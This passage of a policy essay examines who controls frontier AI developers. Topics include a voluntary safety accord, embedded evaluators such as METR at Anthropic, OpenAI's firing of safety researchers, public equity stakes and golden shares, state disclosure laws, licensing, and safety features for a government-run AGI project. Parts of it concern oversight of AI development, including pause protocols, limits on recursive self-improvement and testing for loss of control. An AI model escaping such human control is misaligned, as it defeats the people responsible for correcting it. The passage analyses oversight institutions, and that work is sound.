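| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes what they find | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The fourth layer matters most for control because independent directors can order a change, while an auditor who reports to the chief executive can do little if the chief executive ignores the report. But the directors' independence has limits at Meta, where Zuckerberg has a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace any of them. None of the layers gives anyone outside a company the power to stop a training run or a release.

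The accord is not legally binding. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, may be able to enforce it indirectly, because a company that advertises an audit and never commissions one could be deceiving its customers. But Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

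The signatories disagree about how far the accord goes. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Either view fits the text, which states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, welcomed the accord as a path to a standard of self-regulation, though one with questions still open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

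### What embedded evaluators do

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, whereas an ordinary auditor requests documents, inspects them and leaves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to hosting a team of embedded evaluators and urged governments to require the same of its rivals. He suggested METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model.

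Embedded evaluators improve on pre-release testing mainly because they have access to training. An outside tester who receives a finished model learns little about how the company used it internally in the months before release. An embedded evaluator can see whether engineers are using an unreleased model to build its successor, or whether the company carried out a pause it announced. Amodei considers this access the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down.

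Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators have no power to halt anything, so their influence depends on what they can find out and whom they can tell.

It also depends on who can dismiss them. The blogger SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A company that threw out its evaluators would embarrass itself, but it could quietly narrow their access or let a contract lapse. Anthropic's trustees, or the independent board committee that the accord calls for, could instead hire the evaluators for a fixed term and keep the sole right to dismiss them, so that executives would have no say over the jobs of the people examining them.

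### METR's assessment and its redactions

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an outside study based on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI that helps with the research.

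This is the kind of measurement that OpenAI has said policymakers lack. In a separate review, METR also found that its host, Anthropic, had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones, so it is unclear whether METR's findings influenced the statement.

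Readers cannot check METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up too. That worry is plausible, since describing how AI speeds up research partly explains how to do it. But the redactions also let Anthropic decide which evidence against it the public may see. Anthropic could give up that power and still keep the details from competitors by giving a complete copy to a government testing body such as CAISI, which could check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion.

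### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff, and employees who fear for their jobs will say less. On 9 October 2026, ten days after Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

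OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

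Both accounts could be true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share more than the company permits, and a company can enforce a genuine rule most strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders cannot tell what happened without seeing the messages. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff now have a reason to hesitate before answering METR's questions. A written list of what employees may tell an evaluator, agreed before the work begins, would protect them and make a real breach easier to prove.

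### Can evaluators work without penalties?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the comparison in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and a bank that defies them faces heavy fines. Without that threat, he argues, the industry captures its monitors. He cites as a parallel Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

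Karpf also argues that low pay would tempt evaluators to join the company. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that, $80,000, would eventually apply for a job there. Paying evaluators as much as employees would remove the temptation, but the money would probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. A levy on all developers, paid into a fund that none of them controls, would weaken this objection but would not answer the point about fines.

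Karpf also distrusts the plan's source. He believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to make its rivals follow practices Anthropic has already adopted. He thinks Anthropic would revise any of those practices that got in its way.

The two men disagree less about compulsory access than this suggests. In his first essay, Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and in his second he includes them among five principles for legislation. The two differ over whether voluntary access is worth much in the meantime. Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise. He expects other companies to copy them, because recruits and customers prefer responsible developers.

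There is some evidence for this. The accord came less than three weeks after his first essay and included outside evaluators, although its signatories promised only an assessment of their controls, which is much less than giving evaluators a desk and the access an employee has. Early trials also help lawmakers see the difficulties. Before November, a legislator drafting a rule on evaluators might not have thought to limit redactions. The dispute at OpenAI is a reason to protect employees who talk to evaluators as well as the evaluators themselves. And METR's published disagreement with Anthropic's risk report is evidence that, contrary to what Karpf's comparison with Enron would suggest, an assessor without legal powers can still contradict its host in public.

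But voluntary arrangements can also take the place of law. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and an accord that looks like a solution makes it easier for him to do so. These arrangements will also give lawmakers a lopsided picture, because they involve the developers most willing to let outsiders in. Anthropic's experience can help a legislator decide what access to demand, but it offers little guidance on how to handle a company that refuses, which is where Karpf's fines would matter most.

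## Sharing control through ownership

Courts enforce shareholders' rights, so a developer cannot ignore a shareholder's vote, though it can dismiss its evaluators. In 2026 a senator, a chief executive and President Trump each raised the idea that the American public should own part of the leading AI companies. How much control such a stake would give the public depends on the rights that come with the shares.

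### What a share can carry

Shares can carry rights to income, votes, board seats and blocking rights. Income means dividends and a portion of the price if someone buys the company. Shareholders vote mainly to elect directors and to approve mergers or changes to the charter, and seldom on how the company runs its business. A right to a board seat lets the holder appoint a director without winning an election, and a blocking right lets the holder veto particular decisions.

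An ordinary share gives its owner a right to income and one vote, but a company's charter can separate these rights. Founders of technology companies often keep shares with ten votes each and sell shares with one vote each to the public. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors with stock that earns it no income.

The US government recently took a financial stake in one company without gaining control of it, and gained some control over another without a financial stake. In August 2025 it bought 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion (Klaassen 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*). Much of that money came from grants it had already promised Intel. *Wind of change* describes the stake as a passive holding with no board seats. By July 2026 the stake was worth about five times what the government had paid, according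 to Wilkins and Tucker (2026) in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*.

The US government took a golden share in US Steel, which lets it block specified decisions even if the other shareholders support them. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* reports that the Trump administration demanded the share as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. Within months, Wilkins and Tucker write, the administration had forced the company to reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois. The government could do this without owning a large part of the company or receiving its profits.

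R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* uses "golden share" more loosely, for any partial government stake, which would include the one in Intel. The difference matters for AI because a single share with special rights could stop a developer from handing over its weights, while a 10% stake without such rights could not.

### Senator Sanders's bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would tax every company with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips inside them or advanced robots. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund.

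Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the fund to own half of it. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which opposes the bill, points out that the company could not pay with existing shares, so current owners would keep theirs, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before. The fund would also receive one share for every share the company issued later, including those it gave to employees.

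The bill requires half of every class of share, so the fund would get half the votes even at a company whose founders hold shares with extra votes. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. The directors it elected could put workers' welfare, public safety, competition and the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months.

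A shareholder with exactly half the votes can block anything that needs a majority, but can't pass a measure if everyone else votes against it. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would both block harmful decisions and push for helpful policies. It could probably do both most of the time, since other shareholders rarely all vote or all agree.

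The commission's independence is less certain. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House speaker's. At most four could belong to the same party, but a party that controlled both chambers would write every list. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump has dismissed members of other agencies who had similar protection, so this protection may not hold.

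Other provisions could also work against the bill's aims. The bill bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. This prevents a state-run cartel, but it might also prevent the commission from slowing all the developers down together, which Sanders wants the public to be able to do. As worded, the bill's claim to half of every class of stock would include half of Anthropic's Class T stock. The trustees might then be unable to elect a director without the commission's agreement, which would weaken one of the few existing checks on a developer.

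The third problem is that large payouts would reduce the fund's votes. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion, so that would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. But Wilkins and Tucker, who support public ownership, expect annual dividends only in the tens of billions. To pay out the rest, the fund would have to sell shares, along with their votes. The bill forbids payments that require such a sale, so the public would probably receive far less than 5%.

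Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The incoming Democratic majorities may be more receptive, but Trump could veto it.

### Altman's offer and Trump's remarks

Sam Altman has proposed a much smaller stake. The Financial Times reported on 2 July 2026 that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, a report that BNN Bloomberg carried in *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Under the proposal, other leading American developers would also each contribute 5% to a common fund. Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025, and OpenAI published a version called the "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026.

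A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The new fund would be modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. If the new fund also paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's contribution would yield $2.1 billion, or about $6 per American.

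NBC Palm Springs describes the financial terms but doesn't mention voting rights. Voting rights would make little difference for a stake of this size, because the OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The offer would therefore share a little of OpenAI's income and almost none of the control. The talks were at an early stage in July, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

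A month before that report, on 5 June, Trump said publicly that the government might take stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Tech Times reported in *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He did not specify any voting rights. Anthropic was not in talks about a stake, according to a person familiar with the matter, although the company has proposed a sovereign wealth fund for AI. In November, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) still described a stake in AI as something Washington "wants".

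Wu distinguishes ownership that redistributes AI's economic gains from ownership that strengthens public oversight. The proposals and the two existing holdings differ widely on both measures.

| Arrangement | Public share of the gains | Public control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half | Half the votes, plus directors | Lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| Altman's reported offer | 5% | None specified | Early talks in July 2026 |
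| Trump's remarks | No size given | None specified | No terms announced |
| Intel stake | 9.9% | No board seats | Held since August 2025 |
| US Steel golden share | None | Veto over named decisions | In force |

### Half the shares and a quarter of the votes

Founder shares that carry extra votes can leave even a large public stake without control. Suppose a developer has 1,000 shares. A public fund owns 500 with one vote each, the founders own 100 with ten votes each, and other investors own 400 with one vote each. The fund receives half of any dividend but has only 500 of the 1,900 votes. The founders have 1,000 votes, so they can elect the whole board. They would still have a majority if they owned just 91 of the 1,000 shares.

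Under Sanders's rule, the fund would also get half of the same company's ten-vote shares, so it would hold 100 of those and 400 ordinary shares.

| Holder | Shares | Votes if the fund has only ordinary shares | Votes if the fund has half of each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | 500 | 500 (26%) | 1,400 (50%) |
| Founders | 100 | 1,000 (53%) | 1,000 (36%) |
| Other investors | 400 | 400 (21%) | 400 (14%) |

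Now suppose the fund holds only its 500 ordinary shares and a golden share over transfers of model weights. An allied country's defence ministry offers the developer $2 billion for a copy of its best model. The founders' directors accept, but the fund vetoes the sale. It can do this with only 26% of the votes because the charter requires its consent. But the fund cannot stop the developer from releasing the model as a paid service, rewriting the model specification or keeping the chief executive.

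The founders could try to get around the veto by moving the weights to a subsidiary and selling it, or by training a smaller copy of the model and selling that. They could also use their majority to remove the golden share from the charter. The charter would therefore have to cover subsidiaries and copies, and forbid any change to the golden share without its holder's consent. Even then, the fund would have to go to court to enforce these terms, and a judge who heard the case after the transfer could not recall the weights.

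The fund could sell all 500 of its ordinary shares and keep only the golden share, which carries the veto. This might make it a better guardian, because refusing the ministry's offer would no longer mean giving up the $1 billion it could earn as half-owner.

### Open global investment

A fund that one government controls gives people in other countries no share of the profits or the votes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would instead let people and governments everywhere invest in the companies that develop AGI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, combines five elements:

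- Companies that develop AGI encourage people and institutions around the world to buy their shares.
- Legal and practical obstacles make it hard for any government to seize the companies.
- The companies adopt stronger internal governance than ordinary large corporations have.
- The host government sets rules for responsible AI development, or works with the companies in a partnership.
- Countries add international agreements as far as these are useful and achievable.

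The model can have one leading company or several, and Bostrom does not favor either version. If there is one, which he calls AGI Corp, the host government might help it gain a lead by subsidizing it, letting it buy rivals and limiting their access to chips. With several companies, these measures would not apply, and the result would look much like today's industry with more foreign shareholders. Competition would limit each company's power but make restraint harder, because a rival could sell whatever one company declined to build.

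Foreign ownership is meant to protect the arrangement. If American pension savers, Gulf investment funds and the Chinese state all owned shares, a US president who seized the company would be taking property from voters at home and governments abroad. Some of the company's data centres would be in other countries, which could seize them in return. Rival governments would also have less reason to race against a company whose profits and votes they shared. Bostrom suggests a high limit on any one country's holding, perhaps 20%, so that no single country could dominate the company.

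This protection rests on old and familiar property law, which Bostrom considers sturdier than a new institution that governments create for AGI. It also suits the people who already have power, because they can invest. A United Nations project might be fairer, but he doubts those people would fund it or hand over their companies to it.

The host government would still have more power than the owners. Under Bostrom's model, it could block products, halt development until the company met safety standards, and vet technical staff. It would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell, but a later president could break an informal promise, and Congress could later repeal one written into law. The US government already restrains developers in which it has no stake. It lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models only after intense negotiations,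 and it asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT 5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to NBC Palm Springs. A foreign investor who owned 20% of either company could still have lost access to its models.

Critics also doubt that the model could work in countries such as China, where the state limits foreign investment and has extensive power over companies. In reply to doubts about American promises, Bostrom cites strong demand for US bonds as evidence that investors still trust the country to honour its financial commitments. This is some evidence, but a government would gain much more by seizing the only company with AGI than by defaulting on a bond, and the deterrent to seizure would weaken as the company became more valuable.

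Wealthier people would also have more votes. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though he thinks the realistic alternatives are worse. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave all its citizens equal stakes, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because the 4.2% of the world's people who live there would own everything.

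The comparison works better for income than for control, because whoever holds a majority of the votes can decide everything. The richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth, and shares are even more concentrated, so that 1% might well hold a majority of the votes in AGI Corp. In a nationalised American project with equal votes, a majority would be half of Americans, or about 2% of the world's people. Open investment could therefore give control to fewer people than an American project would if it stayed democratic, though Bostrom is right that it might not. Taxes on the company's profits could still spread the gains to many more people than hold its votes.

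Founder shares could concentrate control again. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, Class A shares carry one vote, Class B ten and Class C 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could hold the others. This would reward governments for joining the framework. But Class C might go to founders and other "key parties", and founders who already have control would have a strong reason to keep those shares for themselves. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely distributed.

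Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objects to the model on moral grounds. He argues that company leaders and early investors have increased the danger of a catastrophe, and that open investment would reward them for it. Bostrom answers that it might be wrong to punish people financially for following the incentives of the time, and that the model is compatible with higher taxes.

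### The dispute over state ownership

Objections to state ownership come from both right and left. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both full government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and government equity stakes, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he argues that officials with a stake in AI would have to decide which companies, technical approaches and uses deserved support, whereas markets discover this by letting companies compete and fail. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, also warned against nationalisation and called Sanders's proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity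 tax'*).

The objection from the left is that public stakes would give the companies power over the government. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's aims (Nathan Sanders is a different person) but expect a government that profits from AI to weaken regulation, suppress competition and push people to use AI where it doesn't belong. They suspect that AI billionaires favour public stakes because they expect to gain more from friendly policies than they give up in shares. That is a guess about motives, but the government would have a real incentive to weaken regulation. In the earlier example, where a 14-day delay to a release cost $280 million in sales, a government that owned half the developer would lose its share of that money by insisting on the tests.

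Wilkins and Tucker, of the Roosevelt Institute, reply that voters now have no say over who sits on OpenAI's board or whether Google puts engagement ahead of accuracy in its models. Public directors could change such policies from the inside. Equity deals can take effect within months, while grants and antitrust cases take years. They concede that a timid government might never oppose management and that a corrupt one might use its seats to enrich the president's family. They propose that Congress supervise how officials vote public shares, as it supervises regulation.

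Both sides cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund is the world's largest. Sanders and Schneier argue that the fund's stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener and that dependence on oil has held back the Norwegian government's climate policy. Wilkins and Tucker answer that the fund has used its votes to limit executives' pay and promote the hiring of women, and that the government has told it to press companies for net-zero emissions by 2050. These claims can all be true, because a fund can vote for reforms that cost it little while its government protects its main source of income.

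Norway's record is also a poor guide to Sanders's fund. The Norwegian fund spreads its money over more than 7,000 companies and loses little if one of them has to slow down. The American fund would be more than three times as large and would hold half of a single industry. If regulators stopped every developer from training larger models, the fund's value could collapse. The commission would therefore have a financial reason to oppose the restraint its votes were supposed to secure.

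Separating the government's share of the profits from its veto power would reduce this conflict. Sanders and Schneier would share the gains by taxing AI companies, for instance through a levy on data centres' energy use. They would influence the industry through a "public option", AI models that public institutions build and run in competition with private ones. Their example, Switzerland's Apertus, is more open than the leading commercial models but much less capable. It may put some pressure on developers to behave better, but it gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous release. A golden share would give the government that power without necessarily giving it profits to protect.

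A golden share would still not address the fear that state and corporate power will merge. The president could withhold consent to a harmless transaction until the company did an unrelated favour, or approve a transfer of model weights to the president's own security services. The Trump administration has already taken stakes in 40 companies, according to Klaassen, who regards them as bids for control. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* criticises the Intel deal as ad hoc and opaque, and contrasts it with the funds that legislatures authorised in Norway and Singapore. For a golden share to restrain the government as well as the company, a law has to list the decisions the share covers, require the holder to publish reasons for each use, and give the share to someone the president cannot easily dismiss.

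## Sharing control within one country's institutions

A law that gives "the government" power over AI usually gives it to one official, and in the United States that official usually answers to the president. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. If Congress gave CAISI a veto over new models without adding other checks, each release would need the consent of a company's chief executive and, in effect, of the president. Only those two would share control, and the president could block a critic's model while approving a supporter's.

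### Dividing power within the state

Lawmakers can reduce this danger by giving parts of the decision to people the president doesn't control. Congress can write the standard that officials apply. An independent regulator whose leaders serve fixed terms can judge individual models, although Trump's dismissal of leaders at other agencies makes that independence doubtful. Courts can overturn decisions that violate the standard.

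An inspector general investigates a federal agency from the inside and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. This is most useful in classified work, which judges and voters rarely see. But inspectors general cannot overrule the agency, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them at once in January 2025.

States have their own legislatures and attorneys general, whom no president can dismiss. Two of those attorneys general already enforce conditions on OpenAI's governance. But states cannot direct the armed forces, and Congress can override their laws.

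How much these institutions can do depends on the legal form of the government's power. A disclosure duty makes developers publish or report information. A licence or release veto stops them from acting without approval. In a government-run project, the state trains the models itself.

| | Disclosure duty | Licence or release veto | Government-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release? | The developer | The developer and a regulator | Officials, and ultimately the president |
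| Who can appeal? | The developer, against a fine | The developer, against a refusal | Nobody, unless a law creates the right |
| Who sees the evidence? | The public, apart from redactions | The regulator, its testers and any judges | Officials and staff with security clearance |
| How could a president misuse it? | Fine critics selectively | Block critics and favour friends | Use the models against opponents |

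### The state disclosure laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

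New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

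The fines are too small to deter much by themselves. A developer that sells $20 million of access a day earns $1 million in 72 minutes. The laws matter more for the evidence they produce. The Illinois audits should help most with this, because an auditor can check what a company chooses to write about itself. California lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, so outsiders face the same problem they do with Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings.

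In Amodei (2026), *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive describes all three as transparency laws. He says his company supported them because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the worst dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for better rules later. He thinks it is now time for those rules because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose serious risks to computer security.

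### Licences on the aviation model

Amodei's example for the next stage is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. Frontier models would undergo compulsory tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. His essay of November 2026 goes further, since it would let the government stop a developer from training a model or using it internally. It sets out five principles for a federal law, which Stanton summarises:

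- Developers assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the government can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
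- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. A much more capable model might have to wait before it could work on its successors.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Auditors would also stage mock cyberattacks to test whether a developer could keep its weights safe, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman wrote that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. This is closer to a licence than OpenAI's earlier plan, under which CAISI would test models but could not block them.

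The second principle does the most to share control but is also the easiest to abuse. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process would need at least a written standard, a deadline, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the agency. Under aviation law, for example, if the FAA revokes a certificate, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, and then to a court.

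Some of the evidence in appeals over AI models would be dangerous to publish. Suppose the regulator blocks a model because testers got it to plan attacks on water systems. The testers' prompts are the best proof of the danger, but publishing them would help attackers. The developer needs to see them to repair the model or contest the decision, and judges would have to read them in a closed hearing. The public could still learn which part of the standard the model had failed.

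A developer has a strong incentive to appeal when a regulator refuses approval, but nobody has the same incentive to challenge a careless approval. The FAA left much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Congress could let an inspector general or a state attorney general ask a court to review an approval. These challenges would cause some delay, so it would make sense to limit them to the gravest dangers.

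### Private certifiers

A central regulator might also be too slow. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers change their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version soon describes a system that nobody uses. Legal thresholds also go out of date quickly. Several would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training than the one the thresholds were meant to measure. Ball would therefore regulate the company as a whole, including its research practices and the models it keeps for internal use.

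He proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private certifiers. A developer could choose to submit to one, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer under tort law, the branch of law that covers most injuries. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

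Ball's plan protects companies from the executive better than a licence would, because no official decides whether a particular model can stay on sale. A president could put pressure on one certifier, but the others would remain. The plan does much less to share the developer's power. A company that disliked a certifier's demands could give up its legal protection and release the model anyway, or look for a more lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win customers, but they would still have an incentive to do so.

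Amodei's second principle also allows for licensed private testers, but makes the tests compulsory. The two ideas could be combined if every frontier developer needed a certificate and a regulator assigned the certifiers, perhaps by lot. Developers could not then choose a lenient certifier, and the president would find it harder to arrange a particular result.

### What the new Congress plans

Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts will seek to have independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards and to clarify when companies are responsible for harm their systems cause. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with the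 power to police developers. That agency could hold a licensing power or a veto, while Trahan's office described tests but did not mention a power to block anything.

If every member voted, overriding a veto from Trump would take 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so many Republicans would have to join. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, said this was unlikely. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. A crisis could change Republicans' minds, and Democrats could add AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

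Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX for details of their security practices and of cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. The companies could largely ignore a request from the minority party, but from January the same Democrats can issue subpoenas. Congress will therefore probably see more of the evidence in 2027, even if it gains no say over releases.

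### A government-run project

A president might centralise AI development without waiting for Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. By taking most of the available compute this way, the government could make private frontier training impossible without formally nationalising any company. Lawyers disagree about whether the act would permit this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

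Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but her report sets out three priorities for a centralised project. The project should keep measuring how hard it is to make very capable AI do what its developers intend. It should remain able to abandon the race if the evidence suggests that nobody can win it safely. It should also plan from the start for the world after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty.

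She then proposes seven safety features. They would limit the president to very different degrees.

| Feature | What it involves | Would it limit the president? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular and emergency reports, a channel for dissent, protection for whistleblowers | Only if the reports also reach people outside the executive |
| Pause protocols | Risk thresholds that halt work, and emergency pauses that staff or leaders can start | Yes, if the president cannot order an early restart |
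| Board oversight | Technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions | Yes, if the president cannot dismiss them |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe | Only if they report to Congress as well |
| Geopolitics division | Tracking rivals and planning for crises, including a power grab inside the project | No, it gives advice |
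| Verification project | Technology for checking compliance with international agreements | No, unless the country signs one |
| Automated research plan | Limits, approved by the board, on what AI systems may do in research | Yes, through the board |

The board matters most, because it could refuse to let the project train a new model or give an AI system wider permissions. Its members would be technical experts, chosen for their ability to assess risks such as whether a model might escape human control. That expertise would not help them decide whether the police should use an AI system to monitor a protest, so a second board or a committee of Congress would have to approve that sort of use.

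The reporting rules are the most detailed part of the plan. Technical teams would report at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever a model showed a listed ability, and each time the effective compute behind the models grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI repeated its tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI's rule would trigger six rounds of tests and Google DeepMind's only two.

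For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. But faster reports to the White House would strengthen the executive unless someone else received them too. She lists the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and the risk monitors as recipients. Adding the congressional intelligence committees would give legislators a chance to object while the project was still under way.

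### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested several of these checks. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept a similar term. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

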